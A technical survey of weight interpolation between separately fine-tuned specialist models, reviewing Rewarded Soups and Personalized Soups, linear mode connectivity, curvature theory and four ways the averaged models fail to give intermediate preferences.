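# When interpolating the weights of separately fine-tuned models fails to give intermediate preferences

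## What weight interpolation promises and four ways it can fail

Weight interpolation combines two or more trained neural networks into a new one without further training. Each weight, or parameter, in the new network is an average of the weights in the same position in the originals. In work on aligning AI models with what people want, a developer trains one copy of a model to be as helpful as possible and another to be as harmless as possible, then averages the two in the proportions a user asks for. The developer hopes that the averaged weights will produce an intermediate preference. However, a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights is not in itself a reason to expect this.

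### Policies, rewards and the Pareto front

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A reward is a number that scores the result. For a language model, it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers normally build a chat model by pretraining it on a very large body of text, fine-tuning it (training it further) on example answers, and then fine-tuning it again to raise a reward. For interpolation, they repeat this last stage on several copies that start from the same weights, training each copy, called a specialist, on only one reward.

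Take two rewards, R₁ for helpfulness and R₂ for harmlessness. A preference weight μ between 0 and 1 expresses how much a user cares about the second, so that the user wants the policy with the highest value of

(1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂.

With more rewards, each has its own weight, and the weights sum to one. The direct way to serve this user is scalarized training, which fixes μ and fine-tunes a model on the weighted sum. Several papers call this the MORL baseline, after multi-objective reinforcement learning. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed interpolation as a substitute because a slight change in preference can change the best policy a good deal, so a developer would need to train and store practically one model for every preference.

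One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so between any two policies on the front, a higher score on one reward comes with a lower score on another. Nobody knows the true front for a large model, so researchers compare the fronts that two methods produce under the same training conditions, often by hypervolume. With two rewards, hypervolume is the area of all score pairs that lie above a chosen reference point and that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. A larger area means a better front.

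Suppose two specialists score (10, 2) and (2, 10) on two rewards. Measured from (0, 0), they cover an area of 10 × 2 + 2 × 10 − 2 × 2 = 36. Adding a third model at (6, 6) would raise the area to 52, and adding it at (8, 8) instead would raise it to 72. The area depends on the reference point, and conventions differ. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better in their results.

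### Averaging the weights

For two specialists with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the interpolated model is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂,

where λ, the interpolation coefficient, runs from 0 (the first specialist) to 1 (the second). It is easy to confuse λ with μ. The first is a share of a model and the second a share of a reward, and nothing forces the model at λ = 0.3 to be the best policy for a user with μ = 0.3.

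The technique was used earlier in image classification. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model on the same task, varying the learning rate, random seed and other settings, and averaged copies instead of keeping only the best. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the averaged version of a large vision model reached 90.94% accuracy, against 90.78% for the best single copy. This average was a "greedy soup", which includes a copy only if it does not lower accuracy on held-out data. For a smaller model, averaging all 72 copies gave 79.97% accuracy, below the best copy's 80.38%, while the greedy soup reached 81.03%.

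A rewarded soup is the family of models θ(λ) between specialists trained on different rewards. It uses the same arithmetic as Wortsman and colleagues, but it aims for control over several objectives rather than accuracy on one. They could leave out a copy that made the average worse, but a developer whose harmlessness specialist mixes badly with the other has to keep it, because the user has asked for some harmlessness.

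The specialists are often LoRA adapters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a model's pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, this cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Adapters make it practical to keep a specialist for every reward, but there are two ways to average them. Adding ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) to W₀ gives the midpoint of the two models' weights. Averaging B₁ with B₂ and A₁ with A₂ before multiplying instead gives an addition of ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂), which includes two cross terms that neither specialist contained. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) merges its adapters "tensor by tensor", which suggests the second procedure.

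The main alternative to interpolation is a conditioned policy, a single model that takes the preference weight as an input. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, writes it as π(a | s, w), the probability of action a in situation s given preference w, with the same parameters for every w. For a language model, the input can be ordinary words. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's query. A conditioned policy is trained on many preferences, including compromises, whereas an interpolated model is not trained on the compromise it is meant to produce. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore call merging a heuristic, with no guarantee that the result behaves like a model trained for the target preference weight.

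### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the weights of most pairs of networks gives a useless network. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) took image classifiers with random starting weights, trained two copies of each on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results. Both ends were accurate, but for all but the smallest network, error rose to the level of random guessing in between. This rise disappeared when they trained the network before copying it. A small classifier needed 3% of the full training, and a larger one needed about 20%. They call two networks linearly mode connected when the highest error on the line, minus the mean error of the two ends, is close to zero.

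Pretraining can supply the shared start. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two copies that they had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and clear barriers between copies trained from random weights, even from identical random weights. The pretrained pairs also ended up much closer together. On a set of clip-art images the distance between their weights was 178, against 822 for the pairs that began at random. (Aligning the hidden units of independently trained networks, by permuting them, is the other known route to connectivity, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026).)

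Distance matters for a reason that one can write down. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on the damage from averaging. If the slope of the loss cannot change faster than some constant L, the loss of the halfway model exceeds the average loss of the two ends by at most

(L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Doubling the distance between the specialists therefore quadruples the maximum possible damage, though the actual damage may be far smaller or absent.

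Starting from the same weights makes connectivity likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between LoRA updates from different training methods and measured the loss on correct answers to school mathematics problems. The loss changed steadily between supervised fine-tuning and an offline form of reinforcement learning, but there was a sharp barrier past the halfway point between two other methods, RIFT and DPO. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, produced models that write longer solutions, which inflates the measure. According to the paper, the barrier is real even after accounting for length.

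With several rewards the definition needs extending, and Rame and colleagues require that, for every reward R and every λ,

R(θ(λ)) ≥ (1 − λ)R(θ₁) + λR(θ₂).

The right-hand side is the chord, the straight line between the two specialists' scores. Its midpoint is (6, 6) for the invented specialists. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) states the same condition for accuracy, but Song and Zheng use a looser definition, which requires only that the interpolated model be about as good as the worse of the two ends. The difference is slight for two accurate classifiers, but specialists are expected to be poor at each other's objective, so a midpoint model at (3, 3) would pass the looser test with half the chord's score on each objective.

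### Four failures

The table takes the invented specialists at (10, 2) and (2, 10) and supposes four different outcomes when a developer interpolates between them.

| Failure | Invented scores | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Interior collapse | (1, 1) at λ = 0.5 | Scores of interpolated models against the chord |
| Non-monotonic response | First score runs 10, 4, 7, 2 as λ goes from 0 to 1 in equal steps | Each reward separately, at several values of λ |
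| Dominated path | (6, 6) at λ = 0.5, while direct training reaches (8, 8) | A scalarized training run for the same compromise |
| Miscalibrated coefficient | (9, 3) at λ = 0.5, with balance only at λ = 0.8 | Scores at λ = μ against the trade-off requested |

In an interior collapse, the interpolated models fall below the chord on every objective. A model at (1, 1) is less helpful than the harmlessness specialist and less harmless than the helpfulness specialist, so the user would be better off with either specialist. Testing at λ = 0.5 will often reveal the collapse, but it can miss a barrier that lies off-centre. Hypervolume does not penalise the collapse, since the specialists alone cover an area of 36 and adding a model at (1, 1) leaves the area at 36.

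A response is non-monotonic when a score both rises and falls as the coefficient moves in one direction. In the example, a user who moves λ from one third to two thirds to get less of the first objective gets more of it, because the score rises from 4 to 7. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for conditioned policies that would also work here. The check ranks the settings by the weight on an objective, ranks them again by the score obtained, and computes Spearman's correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when one reverses the other. In the game Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, meaning the agent tended to achieve less of it as its weight went up. Looking at the curve is safer, because the correlation is only a summary and can be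 high even when the response is non-monotonic, as with the sequence 10, 4, 7, 2, where it is 0.8.

A bend in the curve is a gain when the score rises above that of both specialists. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on two models of aesthetic taste, named "ava" and "cafe", and found that mixtures with 10% or 20% of the cafe specialist scored higher on ava than the ava specialist did. The ava score therefore rises before it falls as the share of cafe grows. Wortsman and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where the most accurate point often lay between two fine-tuned models. A bend is a failure when the score dips below the chord and then recovers, as in the invented sequence.

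A dominated path shows no fault when its models are compared only with the specialists. The models lie on the chord, their scores move in the expected order, and linear mode connectivity, which makes only that comparison, holds. Finding the fault requires comparing them with a model from the scalarized training run that interpolation was meant to avoid. Such comparisons have had mixed results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained a code-writing model several times against checkers of different strictness, and interpolation between two of the resulting models recovered the whole trade-off that the separate runs had traced. Tsoi and Dönmez merged adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained at various balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the merged models did not consistently match models trained directly at the target balance. This was an easy test for merging,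 since they merged neighbours on a grid of six balances rather than two distant specialists. But they trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the gap.

If the coefficient is miscalibrated, a developer who sets λ = 0.5 for a user who wants equal weights gets a model that scores (9, 3), close to a pure specialist. The balanced model, which scores (6, 6), is at λ = 0.8, and a developer who knows this can correct the mapping from requested weights to λ. This is the mildest of the four failures once it is measured, but the usual measurements don't detect it. Rank correlation is 1 because the scores move in the right order. On a plot of one score against the other, (9, 3) lies exactly on the line between the specialists. The weighted sum at μ = 0.5 doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 6 for both (9, 3) and (6, 6).

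Hypervolume depends only on the scores a set of models achieves, not on the coefficients used to produce them. A high hypervolume therefore doesn't mean that a model follows the preference it is given. In a multiplayer battle game tested by de las Heras Molins and colleagues, an agent with no preference input had a hypervolume of 1.33, while an agent that took the preference as an input and followed it on two of three objectives had only 0.37. For interpolated models, Rame and colleagues choose λ by either copying μ or testing several values on held-out examples. Only testing protects against a miscalibrated coefficient, and only if the test measures the balance of the scores as well as their weighted sum.

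## Rewarded Soups: the original evidence and its exceptions

The strongest case for interpolation comes from "Rewarded Soups", the paper that first proposed it for several rewards. Rame and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference, with experiments on text, images and a simulated walking robot. The interpolated models did well in most of them. The language model had 7 billion parameters and is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The appendix deserves as much attention as the main results because it reports cases in which a model trained directly for a compromise between rewards did better, and gives a theory of how large that difference can be.

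### Two hypotheses and a recipe

Suppose a developer has N rewards, R₁ to R_N, and a specialist θᵢ for each. A soup has one coefficient λᵢ per specialist. The coefficients are zero or more and add up to one. Rame and colleagues rest their method on two working hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 extends the chord condition of the previous section to any number of specialists. For each reward R_k and every choice of coefficients,

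R_k(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢR_k(θᵢ).

According to Hypothesis 2, the set of all soups, {Σ λᵢθᵢ}, covers the Pareto front, meaning that every combination of scores on the front has a soup that achieves it.

Hypothesis 2 is much more demanding than Hypothesis 1, since a dominated path can satisfy Hypothesis 1 but not Hypothesis 2. Because the true Pareto front is unknown, Rame and colleagues test Hypothesis 2 by comparing soups with scalarized training runs that differ from the specialists' runs only in the reward.

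Under Hypothesis 2, Rewarded Soups shows in Lemma 1 that if a user's preference is a weighted sum of the rewards, with preference weights μ, some interpolation of the fine-tuned models is optimal for that user. The best model for the weighted sum must lie on the Pareto front, because any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. The interpolated models cover the front, so one of them has the same scores as the best model. The lemma guarantees that suitable interpolation coefficients λ exist, but not that λ equals μ.

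The recipe has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one specialist per reward, all from the same starting weights.
2. Draw a number of coefficient sets at random, build the soup for each, and keep the one that scores highest on the user's reward on held-out examples.
3. Answer new queries with that soup, which costs no more to run than a single model.

Only the first step involves training. To measure how much training this saves, Rame and colleagues averaged the user's reward over all preferences between two objectives, using 11 values of λ for the soup. Scalarized training needed many more runs to match the soup, which needed only two.

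### Summaries, captions and images

The language experiments start from an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. Rame and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for one or two passes over the data. In the main task, the model writes a one-sentence summary of a Reuters news article or a Reddit post. One reward model favours complete summaries and the other favours faithful ones. For both datasets, and for a captioning task described below, they also trained scalarized models at a range of preference weights, so whole fronts can be compared. The table gives the hypervolumes, which they define so that lower is better.

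| Task | Rewards | Soup | Scalarized training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The soup was about 8% worse on Reuters, less than 1% better on Reddit and equal on captions. In the summary tasks, the soups also scored above the straight line between the two fine-tuned models' scores. These results support the view that two training runs can replace many with little or no loss in performance.

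The summaries change as one would hope, tending to lose details but stay grammatical as λ moves from the completeness specialist to the faithfulness specialist. For an article about mobs in Malawi hunting supposed vampires, the completeness specialist's summary includes the killings, the United Nations, the US embassy and the no-go zones, and is cut off mid-sentence by the length limit. The faithfulness specialist's summary is only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." Rame and colleagues checked fluency with perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, and the soups' values lay between those of the specialists.

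Rewarded Soups also tests answers to technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant, with one scalarized run for each pair of rewards, at equal weights. The soup's front passed through the point this run reached. However, the reward models in these tasks all judge whether an answer is adequate, and differ mainly in their architecture and training, so models fine-tuned on two of them have nearly the same objective and should be easy to average. None of the language experiments sets helpfulness against harmlessness, the trade-off developers most often want to control, so the hardest conflict tested in text was between completeness and faithfulness.

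Rame and colleagues started with one of the best networks for captioning photographs and trained specialists on standard measures of overlap with human captions. BLEU1 measures how many of the caption's words also occur in the human ones, and ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the model recovers. As λ moved from the BLEU1 specialist to the ROUGE specialist, both scores changed steadily, BLEU1 along a straight line and ROUGE along a curve. Setting λ = μ was close to optimal for every preference they tried, and so was choosing λ on held-out images. An equal average of five models, each trained on a different metric, improved on the starting network on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting network's developers had already optimized.

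The image generator is a diffusion model with 2.2 billion parameters. For each of the two aesthetic rewards, "ava" and "cafe", Rame and colleagues generated 10,000 images, discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned on the rest. The soup's front was better than the one from scalarized training. Soups with 10 to 20% of the cafe specialist scored higher on ava than the ava specialist did. The two rewards have much in common, since training on ava also raised the cafe score, although training on cafe left the ava score poor.

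A soup can beat a model trained on exactly the reward in question. Rame and colleagues suggest that this happens because averaging smooths out random variation between training runs, as it does when the averaged models share a single task. If so, the comparison slightly favours the soup, because it averages two runs while the scalarized model comes from one. Comparing the soup with an average of two scalarized runs would be fairer. But smoothing can't explain the whole result. When they averaged captioning models that shared a reward and differed only in random seed, the averages varied less but covered only a small part of the front.

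The result was more modest in one task, where the model had to find the object in a photograph that a phrase describes. Three specialists were fine-tuned for small, medium and large objects. Averaging their weights equally only recovered the starting model's performance. Scalarized training on the three rewards did no better, so neither method helped a user who cared equally about all sizes.

A newer test supports the summarization results. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a later and smaller model, to summarize Reddit posts. They used the same two reward models, added a third, DeBERTa, and weighted all three equally. They also tested repeated merging, in which the specialists train for 40 steps, merge, and then all continue from the merged weights, for 160 steps in total. Merging after every step would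 amount to scalarized training, because averaging one step on each reward gives one step on the average reward. Merging only at the end gives an ordinary soup. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarized training | 0.653 | 0.578 | 0.386 |
| Soup | 0.673 | 0.581 | 0.430 |
| Repeated merging | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.440 |

In summarization, the soup beat scalarized training on all three rewards, but the comparison favored the soup because Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of coefficients for it and kept the one with the highest average reward. The soup's average reward was 1.306 against 1.291 for scalarized training in molecule design, and the two were almost identical in DNA sequence design. Repeated merging had the highest average in all three tasks and dominated the soup in summarization, so better compromises existed than those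 a single merge produced. The experiments cover only users who want equal weights, so they don't show whether an 80/20 soup would serve a user who asked for 80/20.

### Where scalarized training won

In the 2023 paper, the soup lost its advantage over scalarized training when the captioning rewards were less similar. Rame and colleagues judged similarity by how much training on one reward changed the scores on the others. BLEU4, which counts matching four-word phrases, was closer to ROUGE than BLEU1 was. METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms, was the outlier, and training on it made the other scores worse. The soup clearly did better than scalarized training with BLEU4 and ROUGE as the rewards. The two methods were level with BLEU1 and ROUGE, and scalarized training did better with BLEU1 and METEOR.

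The choice of model also made less difference to the scores in the plots where the soup won. In the plots that Rame and colleagues supplied with their first submission, the BLEU4 and ROUGE axes each cover less than 0.01, so the soup's clear lead there amounts to thousandths. In the METEOR plot, where the soup lost, the BLEU1 axis covers about 0.07.

For image generation, Rewarded Soups also tests a third reward alongside the aesthetic rewards ava and cafe. It comes from an "nsfw" detector that estimates how likely an image is to be safe to show. Scalarized training on all three rewards scored higher than the soup. The paper suggests that the detector may work against the aesthetic rewards because it flags poor images less often, so a model can raise its safety score by generating worse images. It proposes training one model on all three rewards first, then starting the specialists from that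 model.

The soup also missed better trade-offs between BLEU1 and ROUGE. Rame and colleagues improved the front by interpolating between the specialists and a model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards, and they acknowledge that this shows limits to Hypothesis 2. A scalarized model slightly beat the soup in their humanoid experiment too. Later work proved that the hypothesis cannot hold in general, as the section on multi-objective decoding explains.

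These are dominated paths, as defined in the previous section. Rame and colleagues report that Hypothesis 1 held throughout, so the soups did not collapse. Using CIDEr as the second reward also gave disappointing results, because the starting network's developers had already optimized it for CIDEr. Further training on CIDEr improved neither that score nor any other, so it produced no useful specialist to mix in.

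The paper's abstract and conclusion mention none of this. In an appendix of questions and answers, which was not in the supplement first submitted, Rame and colleagues concede that soups are "likely to produce less favorable results" when the rewards are fully antagonistic. They offer two explanations. Specialists trained on opposed rewards end up further apart in weight space, which may break linear mode connectivity. Opposed rewards may also differ in curvature, meaning that they are sensitive to different weights, and the paper's theory allows larger losses in that case.

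Rewarded Soups provides some evidence on the distance between specialists' weights. Longer training should also increase that distance, and the soups still performed well when the number of training steps was doubled for the Reuters summaries and the captions. That is reassuring for those pairs of rewards, but the rewards within each pair aren't strongly opposed. The curvature explanation is harder to assess because it depends on the theory.

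### How curvature sets the best coefficient

The theory begins with a simplification. Near its peak, a smooth function looks like an upside-down bowl, so Rame and colleagues treat each reward as exactly that:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

The specialist θᵢ sits at the peak of its own reward. The curvature ηᵢ measures how quickly the reward drops as the weights move away. A user's weighted reward, Σ μᵢRᵢ, is a sum of such bowls and has a single peak, which lies where the slopes cancel:

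Σ μᵢηᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0.

Solving for θ gives

θ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the specialists, so the best possible model for the user is a soup with λᵢ proportional to μᵢηᵢ, the preference weight times the curvature (Lemma 2). The best coefficients therefore equal the preference weights only when the curvatures are the same.

A model with a single weight shows how large the difference can be. Let

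R₁ = −θ² and R₂ = −9(θ − 1)².

The specialists are at θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the soup at coefficient λ is θ = λ. The curvatures are 1 and 9. For a user who weights both rewards equally (μ = 0.5), Lemma 2 gives λ = 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. The rewards there are −0.81 and −0.09, with a mean of −0.45. If the developer copies the preference weight and sets λ = 0.5, the rewards are −0.25 and −2.25, with a mean of −1.25. The model at λ = 0.5 is best for a user with μ = 0.1, who cares nine times as much about the first reward as about the second.

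Both working hypotheses hold in this example, and the only problem is a miscalibrated coefficient. At λ = 0.5, the soup is above the chord's values of −0.5 and −4.5 on the two rewards. Every θ between 0 and 1 is on the Pareto front, because any move towards one specialist lowers the other's reward. Each reward also changes steadily with λ.

Curvature is hard to measure in a large network, but with two rewards a developer doesn't need to measure it. Let Δ₁ be the amount of R₁ lost by moving from the first specialist all the way to the second, and Δ₂ the amount of R₂ lost by moving the other way. A step in the proof of Lemma 3, which allows a more complicated kind of curvature, gives the best coefficient as

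λ = μΔ₂ / ((1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂).

In the example the gaps are 1 and 9, and the formula again gives 0.9. To use the formula, the developer only has to score both specialists on both rewards. If the gaps are equal, λ = μ is the best choice. This would explain why copying μ worked for BLEU1 and ROUGE, if their gaps were similar.

The formula also shows that the miscalibration depends on the units of the rewards. Dividing R₂ by 9 in the example makes both gaps equal to 1, so λ = 0.5 is right for μ = 0.5. But equal weight on the rescaled rewards is a different preference from equal weight on the original ones. Reward model scores have arbitrary units, so a request for "half helpful, half harmless" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of each reward.

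### One coefficient for every parameter

Lemma 2 assumes that a reward is equally sensitive to every weight in the network. Lemma 3 drops this assumption for the case of two rewards. Moving weight j away from the first specialist lowers R₁ at a rate aⱼ, and moving it away from the second lowers R₂ at a rate bⱼ, so that each reward has its own list of curvatures. (The calculation requires that the effects of different weights simply add up, or that they do so after a rotation of the axes that suits both rewards.)

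The same reasoning as before now applies to each weight separately, and the ideal coefficient for weight j is

cⱼ = μbⱼ / ((1 − μ)aⱼ + μbⱼ).

A weight that matters mainly to R₂ should stay close to the second specialist's value, and a weight that matters mainly to R₁ should stay close to the first's. A soup can't do this, because it applies one λ to every weight. Its shortfall against the best possible model is

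Σ pⱼ(λ − cⱼ)², with pⱼ = ((1 − μ)aⱼ + μbⱼ)dⱼ²,

where dⱼ is the difference between the two specialists in weight j. The best single λ is the average of the ideal coefficients, weighted by pⱼ, and what remains is a measure of how widely they are spread.

Rame and colleagues bound this spread using M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any weight. When both gaps have the same size Δ,

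shortfall ≤ Δ · μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / (μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M).

Suppose that each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's, and that the user wants equal weights. The chord between the specialists is then at 0.5, and the soup scores 0.75 on each reward, whatever M is. The soup falls short of the best possible model by at most about 0.03 for M = 2, 0.17 for M = 10 and 0.24 for M = 100. This bound approaches 0.25 as M grows, and at that limit the best possible model would score 1 on both rewards.

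A network with two weights, x and y, shows where the loss comes from. Put the specialists at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and let

R₁ = 1 − (10x² + y²)/11 and R₂ = 1 − ((x − 1)² + 10(y − 1)²)/11.

The first reward depends mostly on x and the second mostly on y, with M = 10. The soup at λ = 0.5 is at (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.75 on both. The best model for equal weights, at (1/11, 10/11), takes x almost entirely from the first specialist and y almost entirely from the second. It scores about 0.92 on both rewards, so it dominates the soup even though the soup comfortably passes the chord test. The difference in scores is 0.17, which shows that the bound can be reached exactly.

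Rame and colleagues point out that methods that give each weight its own coefficient would avoid this loss, but these methods must estimate the curvature for every weight, which is difficult with billions of parameters. The bound applies only to the best λ for the user. A developer who sets λ equal to μ can lose more. In the one-weight example, the best soup has no shortfall, but the soup at λ = 0.5 is 0.80 short.

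The lemma only weakly supports the curvature explanation for METEOR and nsfw. Opposed rewards can have the same curvature. With R₁ = −θ² and R₂ = −(θ − 10)², the specialists are far apart and each scores very badly on the other's reward, yet M = 1 and a soup is optimal for every preference. The soup does worse when the two rewards depend on different weights, which can happen with or without a conflict between them. A larger M also raises only the upper bound on the loss, so the actual loss can stay small. One would have to estimate the curvatures of the METEOR and BLEU1 rewards to know whether they explain why the soup lost.

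### What the theory assumes away

Lemma 4 shows why a soup should produce sensible output, without assuming quadratic rewards. When two specialists are close in weight space, each one's output is roughly the soup's output plus a slope multiplied by the difference in weights between that specialist and the soup. The slope terms cancel in the weighted average of the two outputs. Interpolating the weights therefore gives nearly the same output as averaging the specialists' predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. In the captioning experiment, averaging the predictions worked somewhat better, but it requires running two networks. Neither average is necessarily the best compromise. *PoEM* (2026) shows that, under idealized training, the ideal policy for a weighted reward is a product of the specialists' policies.

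A more serious limitation is that the quadratic theory rules out two of the four failures by assumption. It models each reward as an upside-down bowl, which is concave, so a straight line (a chord) between any two points on it never rises above the surface. A soup therefore scores at or above the chord on every reward, and Hypothesis 1 follows from the assumption without any lemmas. Interior collapse is impossible, and so is a non-monotonic response, since each reward can only fall as the weights move away from its own specialist. Only the dominated path and the miscalibrated coefficient can occur, so the theory can't be used to estimate how likely the other two failures are.

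One of the paper's own results doesn't fit the theory. Interpolating the ava specialist's weights toward the cafe specialist's raised the ava score, so fine-tuning had not taken the ava specialist to the peak of the ava reward, where adding some of the cafe specialist could only lower the score. The improvement was welcome, but it also means that the reward surface between the two models was not the one the theory assumes.

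Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, extended the theory beyond exact quadratics. They interpolate between models that generate traffic for testing self-driving cars, one specialist leaning towards dangerous situations and the other towards realistic ones. Their theorem requires only that each reward be smooth and curve downwards everywhere in the region by at least some fixed amount. The shortfall of the best soup is then at most

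C‖θ₂ − θ₁‖²,

where C depends on the user's preference, the mix of rewards that each specialist trained on, and the shape of the rewards. This fits the distance explanation better than Lemma 3 does, since the possible loss grows with the square of the distance between the specialists. In their experiments the interpolated models' rewards stayed close to the chord or exceeded it. But the theorem still assumes concave rewards, so it excludes interior collapse in the same way.

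The assumption is most plausible when the specialists have changed little from a good shared starting point, as with a LoRA adapter after one or two passes over the data, and least plausible when training has moved them far apart, as strongly opposed rewards may do. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning from several people's preferences, found that interpolated policies for a simulated running robot did not give adequate compromises, and suggested the loss of linear connectivity as the reason.

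## Personalized Soups: merged models against prompted models for individual users

Rewarded Soups left strongly opposed preferences largely untested. Later the same year, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) merged specialist models to suit each user's tastes and compared the result with a single model given the user's preferences in its prompt. The two methods performed about equally well. The preferences included opposites such as friendly and unfriendly answers, but no user in the experiment wanted anything between two opposites, so the result is not evidence that merging produces intermediate preferences.

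### Six specialists and eight kinds of user

Jang and colleagues describe a user's wishes along three dimensions, each with two opposed poles.

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school pupil could easily understand the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
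| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

Each user picks one of two poles on each of three dimensions, which gives eight kinds of user. One kind wants elementary, informative and friendly answers, and another wants expert, concise and unfriendly ones.

The base model was Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. Jang and colleagues took 10,000 prompts and had a larger model, Tulu-30B, write pairs of answers to suit each pole. GPT-4 then chose the answer in each pair that suited the pole better. They trained reward models on these choices, along with comparisons against neutral and unsuitable answers, and used PPO to train one LoRA specialist per pole in a single pass over the prompts. To serve a user, they interpolated between the three specialists that matched the user's wishes. They do not report the coefficients.

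The main rival, Prompted-MORL, is a conditioned policy. Jang and colleagues trained one model with PPO on all eight combinations, writing the user's three wishes into the prompt and rewarding the model with the average of three scores, one for each wish. They also compared the merged models with four simpler baselines:

- Tulu-7B with no information about the user.
- Tulu-7B after ordinary reinforcement learning from feedback (RLHF), with GPT-4 choosing the generally better answer.
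- Tulu-7B with the three wishes in its prompt and no further training.
- A multitask model, which learned to imitate the answers GPT-4 had preferred for each of the six poles.

### A near tie

The test used 50 open-ended prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge decided which one better met each of the user's three preferences. An answer won if it was judged better on more preferences than it was judged worse, and the win rate leaves out ties. For each pair of methods, GPT-4 judged 400 comparisons, and 24 crowdworkers hired by Jang and colleagues together judged 240. The table gives the merged models' win rate against each rival, with two columns for the crowdworkers because the percentages in the paper's main results do not always match the counts in its appendix.

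| Rival | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers, as reported | Crowdworkers, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, no information about the user | 59.9% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Tulu-7B after RLHF | 54.9% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Tulu-7B with the wishes in its prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% | 55.1% |
| Multitask model | 53.4% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Prompted-MORL | 53.0% | 43.8% | 43.8% |

GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 174 comparisons and Prompted-MORL in 154, with 72 ties. The crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL by 86 to 67, with 87 ties. Neither lead is large enough to show which method is better. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a lead at least as big as GPT-4's about 29% of the time, and one at least as big as the crowdworkers' about 15% of the time. These figures treat every comparison as independent, but the same prompts recur for all eight kinds of user, so the real uncertainty is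 probably greater.

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed on the winner for six of the eight kinds of user. They disagreed most about expert, concise and unfriendly answers, where GPT-4 preferred the merged model by 25 to 10 and the crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL by 10 to 7. These counts are too small to show which users merging suits best.

The modest win rates against models not adapted to the user are more surprising. A model that reliably satisfied all three preferences should easily beat one not adapted to them, yet the merged models beat the RLHF model only about 55% of the time. Either the merged models followed the preferences only weakly or the judges had trouble seeing the difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, Prompted-MORL's win rates were also modest, at 59.5% against the RLHF model and 53.4% against plain Tulu-7B.

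Some of the comparisons also change more than one thing. The multitask model learned by imitation and saw only one preference at a time, so its defeat by the merged model doesn't isolate the effect of merging. The specialists learned from separate reward models, whereas Prompted-MORL did better with a single shared one. Jang and colleagues chose the checkpoint from each training run by its reward on the 50 test prompts, which could inflate the results of all the models they trained with PPO.

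### The cost argument

With the quality so close, the main reason to merge is to reduce training. If there are d dimensions with two poles each, a developer needs 2d specialists to serve 2^d kinds of user. Three dimensions require 6 specialists for 8 kinds of user, which saves little, but ten require only 20 for 1,024. Jang and colleagues argue that the training Prompted-MORL needs grows with the number of combinations, because it must be trained on all of them.

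That last step is an assumption, because a prompted model might cope with combinations it had never seen. Jang and colleagues did not test this by leaving any combinations out of its training. In their main experiment, merging took six policy training runs and Prompted-MORL took one.

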